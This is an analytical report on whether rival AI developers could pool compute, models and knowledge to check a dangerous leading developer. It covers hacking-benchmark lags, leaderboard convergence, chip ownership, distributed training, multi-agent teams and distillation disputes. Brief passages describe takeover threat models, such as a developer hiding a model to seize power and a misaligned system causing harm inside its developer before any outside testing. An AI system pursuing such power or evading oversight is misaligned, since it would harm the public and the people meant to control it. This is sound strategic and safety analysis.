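By these measurements, V4 Pro is five months behind on short hacking tasks, more than seven on long ones, and about eight on CAISI's broad set of tests. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a leader five months ahead has 2.6 times as much as the follower, and one eight months ahead has 4.6 times as much.

AISI also found that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But extra attempts, like the extra copies in Tadepalli's model, don't help with steps the cheaper model can never complete, so low prices raise the amount of work a follower can do more than they raise its level of ability.

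The recent narrowing of the gap may not last. AISI's comparison shows open models catching up with the frontier of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match them.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, could be in first place or well behind depending on the task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). But AISI and CAISI then jointly tested K3 on hacking, and The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. One test measures how far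 a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76%, while K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels. For a coalition facing a dangerous AI system, hacking ability matters much more than skill at web design.

### Do developers catch up where they are weak?

The front-end coding result came from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 to study whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind.

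In one mathematical model, developers divide their investment among several capabilities and try to win as many comparisons as possible. All gaps eventually close if further investment brings ever smaller gains and followers improve by at least a fixed fraction of their gap in each period. The shrinking gains slow the leader down, so the result no longer applies if the leader's gains grow as it advances.

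For the data analysis, they looked at every occasion on which a developer's top-rated model changed. They recorded how much the new model improved on the old one in each of eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and how far the old model had been behind the best rival. Twelve developers had enough releases, with 106 changes of model between them. The regression is:

improvement = η(developer, category) + γ(category, quarter) + β × gap + error

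They estimate β at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12, so a gap 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The estimate is positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

The terms η and γ are *fixed effects*. η accounts for whatever is normal for a given developer in a given category, and γ accounts for whatever happened to everyone in that category in that quarter. If a developer is always 100 points behind in mathematics, η includes those 100 points. β measures only what happens when a developer falls further behind than usual, so a high β doesn't show that a permanent follower is closing its gap.

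#### Could regression to the mean explain it?

If a model's rating is too low by chance because too few people voted, both its gap to the leader and its improvement at the next release look too large. This noise alone would make β positive. Raman and colleagues corrected for it using the known uncertainty of the ratings, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes randomly into two halves and treated the second half as a later release. No model had changed between the halves, so any apparent catching up was noise. It came to about 0.10, a fifth of the estimate, although those votes cover only four months and three of the eight categories.

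This makes luck in the voting an unlikely explanation. But a model can be weak in a category for real, temporary reasons, such as a hurried release or a focus on other skills. The next model may then return to the developer's usual standard. The votes would measure both models correctly, so correcting for noise wouldn't remove the effect.

Two of the study's other results fit this explanation. First, when Raman and colleagues enter the old model's rating and the best rival's rating separately, the old model's rating helps predict the new one's, but the rival's has no detectable effect (−0.08, standard error 0.12). If leaders pulled followers up, a higher rival rating should predict a higher rating for the new model. Second, when they compare categories within the same release, β rises to 0.95. A developer's unusual weak spots therefore disappear almost completely by its next top model, which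 suggests that the developer is evening out its own skills.

The fixed effects probably inflate the estimate too. Developers in the sample average about nine model changes each. If one of a developer's nine ratings is below their average, the other eight must average above it, so a weak model will tend to precede a better one even if nobody is catching up. The corrections for voting noise don't correct this bias. The coefficient is still decent evidence that developers rarely leave a new weakness unfixed, but it is weak evidence that followers converge on the leader.

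#### Did the gaps themselves shrink?

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%. The gap to the 20th shrank by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. These figures describe the whole field, whereas Epoch's record of lead changes covers only the top. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because a few companies released many models.

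The gap between the top model and the 10th may have shrunk partly because more models are now ranked. Tenth place is more selective on a longer list, so its gap to the top would shrink even if the typical model were no closer. The number of developers near the top could likewise have grown because new companies entered the field.

Arena ratings have no maximum, but they may still understate the gap between strong models. If two models both answer an ordinary question very well, voters have little basis for choosing between them, so their ratings move closer together even if one model is much better at harder work. This would help explain why gaps on Arena have shrunk while Epoch's open-weight lag, based partly on difficult benchmarks, has grown slightly.

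The convergence seems real for everyday purposes. Raman and colleagues also examined OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. They found that the "effective number" of developers, which falls when a few have most of the traffic, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers therefore increasingly find several developers' models good enough.

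The developers near the top also have different strengths. Models from Google and Meta are relatively strong at creative writing and weaker at coding and mathematics, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic are relatively good at following instructions and handling long questions. A coalition with varied strengths could in principle do better than its best member. However, none of the eight categories directly tests hacking or AI research, so the study can't show whether followers complement each other in the areas a coalition would need most.

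### Models that outsiders can't use

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test, and developers have better models that they haven't yet released. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case from 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced it in April and that partner organisations used it before any public release. Epoch has no index score for it. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, while Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3. The index therefore put Anthropic five points, or more than four months, behind. But Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, and AISI mentioned its jump in hacking ability alongside that of GPT-5.5. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which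 nearly closed the public gap.

Google DeepMind presented an "AI co-mathematician" on 8 May 2026. Epoch AI lists it as unreleased and without a score. The system is for mathematics, so it may not reflect a general lead, but it is another capability that public rankings don't include.

The lag between public releases can be shorter or longer than the real lag because developers keep some models private. If the leader keeps each new model private for three months and the follower does so for one, a public lag of four months corresponds to a real lag of six. If the follower is more secretive than the leader, the real lag is shorter than the public one. A leader becoming more secretive is the greater danger for the followers. Someone planning to seize power with an AI system would have good reason not to release it, and a misaligned system could cause harm inside the company that built it before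 any outsider had tested it.

### Keeping up with a leader that can be copied

Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products, and sometimes train their models on its outputs (*distillation*). A follower that depends on this help can lag the leader by the same amount as one that doesn't.

Suppose the leader gains 14 index points a year and a follower stays four months behind, a gap of 4.7 points. The follower must also be gaining 14 points a year, but the lag isn't enough to tell how many of those points come from its own research. If half depend on copying and the leader stops sharing, the follower's progress drops to 7 points a year. After a year the gap is 11.7 points, or ten months at the leader's pace, whereas a follower that did all its own research would still be four months behind.

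The steady lags of the past few years therefore show only that followers have kept up with leaders whose models were mostly available to the public, not what would happen if a leader kept its best models private. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its reputation implied. That is plausible if distillation passes on common skills more easily than rare ones, but Moonshot may also have had less compute or put less effort into security.

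## Can several owners combine their compute as well as one owner can?

The AI developer with the most computing power probably uses 10 to 15% of the world's supply, so a coalition of everyone else would start with far more chips. It would lose part of that advantage because its members have separate sites, models and interests. In the running example, the three followers can lose a third of their 60 units before they fall to the leader's 40. Three large developers training one model together would probably lose less than a third. Running many models as a team is less predictable, since teams do much better than a single model on some tasks and much worse on others.

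### Who has the chips?

Analysts compare stocks of AI chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many of these "H100-equivalents" five large American developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
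| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

If OpenAI is the leader, the other four together have 2.5 times as much compute. If OpenAI's compute is at the top of its estimated interval and the others' are all at the bottom of theirs, OpenAI's share is 42%, close to the 40 units in the example. However, all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in these directions at once. Google DeepMind may also have had more compute than OpenAI.

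These figures count chips rather than effective compute. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and six months later its best public model matched OpenAI's. Better methods could explain that, but so could the chips Anthropic added during those six months.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the AI chips in operation. The rest are used to run smaller companies' models, choose which posts and advertisements people see, or generate images and video.

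Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If either became dangerous, the companies it rents from could in principle switch off its chips without having to match its strength. But they would have to notice the danger in time and be willing to lose one of their largest customers.

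Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, about a million H100-equivalents, which is less than OpenAI alone was using. So a coalition of Chinese developers couldn't match a large American one in compute. If the American government took control of every American developer and used AI to seize power, the rest of the world would have only a minority of the chips.

The estimates have several gaps:

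- They leave out chips that smugglers took into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at over 100,000 chips in 2024, which is about half a percent of the world's total.
- They count chips when the maker books the sale. Of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.
- They leave out the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the cloud companies' own customers. Including these would add roughly a quarter to each developer's total.
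- They use each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which can differ from its speed on real work.

### Sites, power and money

The largest data centers supply different developers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its holder has changed several times.

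China has nothing comparable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip's processors. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

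American companies have the chips but struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, and utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. This pushes even a single owner to spread its chips over several sites.

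Money may become the tightest limit. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so it gained share by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute between them, keep growing at those relative rates, and have about 80% within five years. If they split that evenly, each would have 40%. If one were the leader, the other would supply two thirds of the compute in a coalition of everyone else. Without it, the coalition would have only 20% and no hope of matching the leader.

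### How much can a coalition afford to lose?

Let *s* be the leader's share of all the compute and *d* the fraction that the coalition loses by combining. The coalition then has (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) left, and it is level with the leader when

*d* = 1 − *s* / (1 − *s*).

With 40 units against 60, this gives 1 − 40/60, or one third. The result varies widely across the estimates of real developers' compute.

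| Leader, and the coalition against it | Leader's share | Loss that makes the sides equal |
|---|---|---|
| The example, 40 against 20 + 20 + 20 | 40% | 33% |
| OpenAI, against the other four large developers | 28% | 60% |
| The same, if Google DeepMind stays out | 38% | 38% |
| OpenAI at the top of its interval, against the other four at the bottom of theirs | 42% | 27% |
| Google, against every other owner of AI chips | 25% | 67% |
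| OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, against the other three | 54% | The coalition is already weaker |

The formula assumes that both sides use all their chips in the contest. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve its customers. If each of the three followers in the example keeps half of its chips for customers, together they contribute only 30 units, while a leader that cuts off its own customers still has 40. The coalition could therefore lose its majority by continuing to serve customers, even before any losses from technical problems.

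### Training one model at several sites

The most complete way to combine compute is to train a single model on everyone's chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large cloud company that links its own data centres from volunteers who train a model together over the internet. A coalition of developers falls between the two because its sites are large, like the cloud company's, but belong to different owners, like the volunteers' computers.

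Ordinary *data-parallel* training works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The developer divides a batch of training text among the sites.
3. Each site calculates how to adjust every parameter so that the model does better on its part of the batch. This set of adjustments is the *gradient*.
4. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical.
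5. They repeat this with the next batch.

The fourth step requires bandwidth because a gradient contains a number for every parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 such adjustments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take 8 days and the whole run 5,000 years. Over a business line at 10 gigabits a second, each exchange would take 72 minutes and the whole run 32 years.

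A rich enough owner can avoid the problem by laying its own cables. Epoch AI, in its article on power, sketches a training run on 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would process a batch about every five seconds, and each exchange between them would have to fit into a quarter of a second. That would take 4,800 km of fibre carrying 6 million gigabits a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Google has split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has trained a model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

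Several owners could build the same network as a single owner if they planned it together. But a network that crosses state lines requires many permits, and a coalition that formed only after a leader became dangerous would have to use whatever connections already existed.

#### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500, before the sites exchange and average their total changes. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss in model quality. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's on a 10-gigabit line, the exchanges would take about 23 days instead of 32 years. Later versions send one part of the model while the chips work on another, and use fewer digits for each number.

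The copies diverge between exchanges, so averaging them works less well than keeping them identical. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. That is a loss of one third, exactly as much as the three followers can tolerate. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that using 10,000 sites would be like dividing the compute by six.

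Both figures fit a loss factor of *N*^0.195, where *N* is the number of sites. With three sites, the factor is about 1.24, so the followers' 60 units would be equivalent to about 48 units at one site. That is still more than the leader's 40, and the followers would drop to the leader's level only if they also held back a sixth of their chips. The estimate for three sites is an interpolation, and nobody has tested it at the scale of a frontier model. It also assumes that each follower has linked its own data centres well enough for them to count as one site.

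Newer training methods make it easier to pool compute. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing and can be done almost anywhere, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The startup Prime Intellect generated attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model on more than 800 machines in different places, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training.

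#### The largest runs so far

As of December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters. Its sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 7 minutes, so they spent about 16% of the time waiting.

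Internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. However, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model about the size of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin mining machines are worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of that value could support a frontier run. Based on these two cases, Epoch AI expects that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

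This is weak evidence about a coalition of large developers, which would already have the chips. Better evidence comes from the measured loss at eight sites and from single companies' experience with linked data centres. None of the runs that Epoch AI describes combined the chips of two frontier developers, so we can only guess how well rivals would manage it.

Very large training runs may also hit a limit that affects both the leader and a coalition. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips will hold back runs above 2 × 10^28 operations, around 40 times the size of Grok 4's. Past that point, adding chips would help a single run less.

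### Running many models together

Followers could instead keep their own models and divide up the work. They would need almost no bandwidth, because they would exchange questions and answers rather than gradients. The question is whether several models working together get more done than one model with the same total compute.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single *agent* (a model that takes actions with software tools) with four kinds of team. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks work. The agents in a decentralised team discuss the task with one another, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator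 and some discussion.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
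| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but results varied widely by task. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another searches the company's filings and a third considers its operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

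Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. That figure is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and teams gained almost nothing on the command-line tasks even though a single agent scored below 45% on them.

#### Do teams just use more compute?

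A team can look better than a single agent because it does more computing. Kim and colleagues gave both the same maximum number of steps, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that they describe no hard limit on the tokens (pieces of text) used in each attempt. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralised teams took 27.7. Extra computing may account for some of the teams' gain in financial analysis. It also makes their losses on other tasks look worse, because they did more work and still got poorer results.

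*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examines nine studies to see how much the measured benefit of a team of agents depends on what the team is compared with. A fairer comparison than a single answer is to have one model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five answers 74.7%. The debate beat a single answer by 4.5 points, but the vote used the answers that the same five agents gave before they debated, so the discussion made them less accurate and used more compute. Across the studies that allowed a comparison with repeated answers or an equal budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average.

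Discussion is expensive because every agent reads what the others wrote. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If *r* is one half, two rounds among five agents cost as much as 20 separate answers. Two rounds among ten agents cost as much as 65.

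*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that single agents match or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, given the same reasoning budget. In a test of agents that build software, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent is lowest in teams of about eight and higher in larger teams, though token use does not measure the quality of what they build.

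#### Why good agents can talk each other out of the right answer

A simple model in *PACE* helps explain why stronger agents gain less from discussion. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. If 60% start out right, 12% of the whole group switches to the right answer and 6% switches away from it, so the group improves. If 80% start out right, 6% switches to the right answer and 8% switches away, so the group gets worse. Discussion stops helping once 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%, of the agents are right. The real rates depend on the agents and the task, but there is such a threshold whenever discussion sometimes misleads agents who are right.

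Discussion helps more when each agent knows something the others don't. For example, if three people each see a different light switch, they need to combine all three observations to tell whether an odd number of switches are on. Any two of them would still have to guess. Rival developers hold different unpublished discoveries, so a coalition might gain more from sharing than teams whose members all start with the same information.

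Current models aren't necessarily good at this kind of sharing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a problem among copies of an open-weight model and had them debate. The copies did better than a method that used less compute and no discussion, but worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. Only one model was tested, and stronger ones may do better. Still, researchers set up every team in all these studies, so the results measure how hard it is to coordinate before rivalry or secrecy adds any difficulty.

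### Can enough weaker systems replace a stronger one?

People who expect teams to win usually argue from human organisations. No one could have built an atomic bomb or gone to the Moon alone. Even if a hundred people are only ten times as powerful as one, the team is still stronger than any of its members. AI systems should benefit in the same way, since running copies of a model takes far less compute than training it, and many copies can make many decisions at once.

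This is a good argument against imagining the future as one superintelligent agent working alone, but it doesn't help a coalition much, because the leader can run a team too. With 40 units of compute against the coalition's 60, the leader would have fewer copies, but each would be more capable, and a single owner could organise them.

Others think some work requires more ability than any number of weaker workers can supply, as Tadepalli argues about AI research. If so, having more compute than the leader won't help a coalition once the leader can do things the coalition's members can't do at all.

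The disagreement is easier to assess for tasks that can be attempted many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, but more attempts don't help if the chance per attempt is zero. Repetition also requires a way to recognise success, which is easy for a working exploit or a formal proof and hard for a military strategy.

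When each attempt at a task has a small chance of success, the followers' 60 units of compute match the leader's 40 as long as each of their attempts uses the same amount of compute as one of the leader's and is at least two thirds as likely to succeed. If the leader's attempts succeed 10% of the time and the followers' 1%, the followers need more than ten times as many attempts, but they have only enough compute for one and a half times as many. A coalition with a moderate majority of the compute can therefore make up for only a moderate difference in quality.

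Kim and colleagues' results on financial analysis fit this. Google's models scored 28% alone, below the 46.5% that OpenAI's models scored alone, but they reached 74% in centralised teams. OpenAI's models reached 79% in centralised teams, so they kept a lead, though it shrank from about 18 points to 5. The exact figures are doubtful, because the three model families' scores in centralised teams average 72%, while the study gives 63% for such teams overall. In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

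How well a coalition does therefore depends on the task. Searching large amounts of software for flaws, or watching many networks for intruders, can be split into separate pieces, and successes can be recognised, so the side with more compute has an advantage. A better model matters more in a long attack where each step depends on the last. The open-weight models that AISI tested were further behind on such attacks than on short hacking tasks.

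### Trust, secrecy, antitrust and dividing the gains

With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so any member of a joint training run could quit and keep it. Members could avoid this by placing different layers of the model at different sites. The startup Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, but the sites have to send one another data throughout the calculation. Any member could also sabotage the run by sending corrupted updates, which the others would have to detect.

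Epoch AI doesn't expect problems of trust and coordination to prevent large training runs over the internet. But it is thinking of volunteers and small companies, which have fewer secrets to lose than OpenAI or Google. Large developers would also have to agree on the model's design and training data, and make the model run on different kinds of chips.

Renting avoids most of this. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Neither company had to show the other its methods. If two followers rented all their chips to the third, it could use them as a single owner would, though it would then be the new leader, as after a merger. The leader can also rent chips. Anthropic was level with the best developers and xAI was well behind, so their deal widened the difference in compute between them.

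Antitrust law is a further difficulty because both American and European law restrict agreements between competitors. Joint research isn't automatically illegal, and American courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. A joint refusal to supply the leader would be legally riskier. Governments could permit such cooperation in advance, but developers who had to wait for permission in an emergency would lose time.

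Finally, the members have to agree on who gets what. Suppose the stronger side wins a prize worth 100. The three followers can win with their combined 60 units and take about 33 each. But the leader and any one follower together also have 60 units. The leader can offer one follower 50 and keep 50, which leaves both better off. The two abandoned followers, who would otherwise get nothing, can offer that follower 60 to come back and take 20 each. The leader can then offer 30 to one of those two.

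No way of dividing the prize ends the bargaining. The leader and any one follower have a reason to break away unless they already receive the whole 100 between them, which leaves nothing for the other two followers. This holds for each follower in turn, so all three must receive nothing. But then the three followers can do better by joining forces. In cooperative game theory terms, the *core* of this game is empty.

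The leader's offers work only if followers expect the leader to keep its promises. A leader that will soon be strong enough to take everything can't offer anyone a secure share, so followers who see the danger have a strong reason to stay together. If they regard the leader as an ordinary competitor, its offer looks like a good business deal, and the coalition can lose its majority when just one follower accepts.

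## How quickly do followers learn what the leader has discovered?

Followers have often matched a leader's public advances within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Some of that speed comes from followers' own research and some from *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge to them. Diffusion partly makes up for a coalition's smaller or scattered compute, but the leader can slow it down, and it only works while the leader knows something the followers don't.

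### How discoveries spread

Followers learn most easily from published papers, which let them skip the failed experiments behind a result. How much a follower gains depends on its compute, because the methods behind most of the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* save more at larger compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single method that saves more as budgets grow can look from outside like a steady stream of new discoveries. Followers would then have to buy more compute to get some of the gains that looked like knowledge they could copy.

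*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. A follower short of chips has a reason to look for methods suited to small budgets, as university groups already do.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and by June 2026 its best public model matched OpenAI's. But they also needed five years and a great deal of compute, so it's hard to tell how much the knowledge alone helped. Hiring probably spreads knowledge faster between companies in San Francisco than between American and Chinese ones.

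An open-weight model gives a follower a finished system that it can train further. This mostly helps developers who are far behind, since the leaders keep their best models private. Open weights also help American companies learn from Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private too, which would leave followers with fewer strong models to learn from.

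A follower that stole a model's parameters would gain everything the model can do, and its lag would be close to zero until the leader's next model. The thief would still need chips to run the model and wouldn't necessarily learn how to build its successor. Victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it, so the public record is a poor guide to how often it happens. The best-known accusations of 2026 concern models' outputs rather than stolen files. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, for example, OpenAI says the operators didn't compromise a database or break its encryption.

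The last channel is the knowledge that something is possible. Once one company succeeds, its rivals know it can be done, and they can stop spending money on approaches that had looked equally promising. A leader can prevent this only by keeping the achievement itself secret.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and didn't publish its training method in detail. It did announce that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1's parameters and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

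That is fast for a discovery whose details the leader kept secret, and there are at least three explanations. First, o1 showed that the approach worked. Second, DeepSeek was already close, having published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Third, DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of American models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. Just Security also argues that engineering alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's efficiency.

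All three could be true. The February 2024 paper makes it unlikely that DeepSeek learned everything from o1, and if OpenAI's accusation is correct, DeepSeek probably didn't do everything itself either. In any case, hiding the details didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long against a capable follower that knew what to aim for.

### What developers accuse their rivals of

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told American lawmakers about a campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. WDEZ, an American radio station, reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted seven Chinese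 developers.

| Developer accused | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the last two figures can't be added together.

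MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for only about 1%. Even the largest figure is small compared with the text used in a model's main training run. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the nearly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Copied outputs therefore can't replace most of a model's training data. They could still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far fewer examples and care more about their quality.

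Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a new model almost immediately, though training its own model on what it has collected takes longer.

The American government has gone further than Anthropic. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and describes distillation as the "core" of Chinese developers' strategy. It also alleges that DeepSeek used distillation to train both V3 and R1.

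The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, linking part of a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI was still unsure that month, and its president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too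 early" to judge.

#### An independent check

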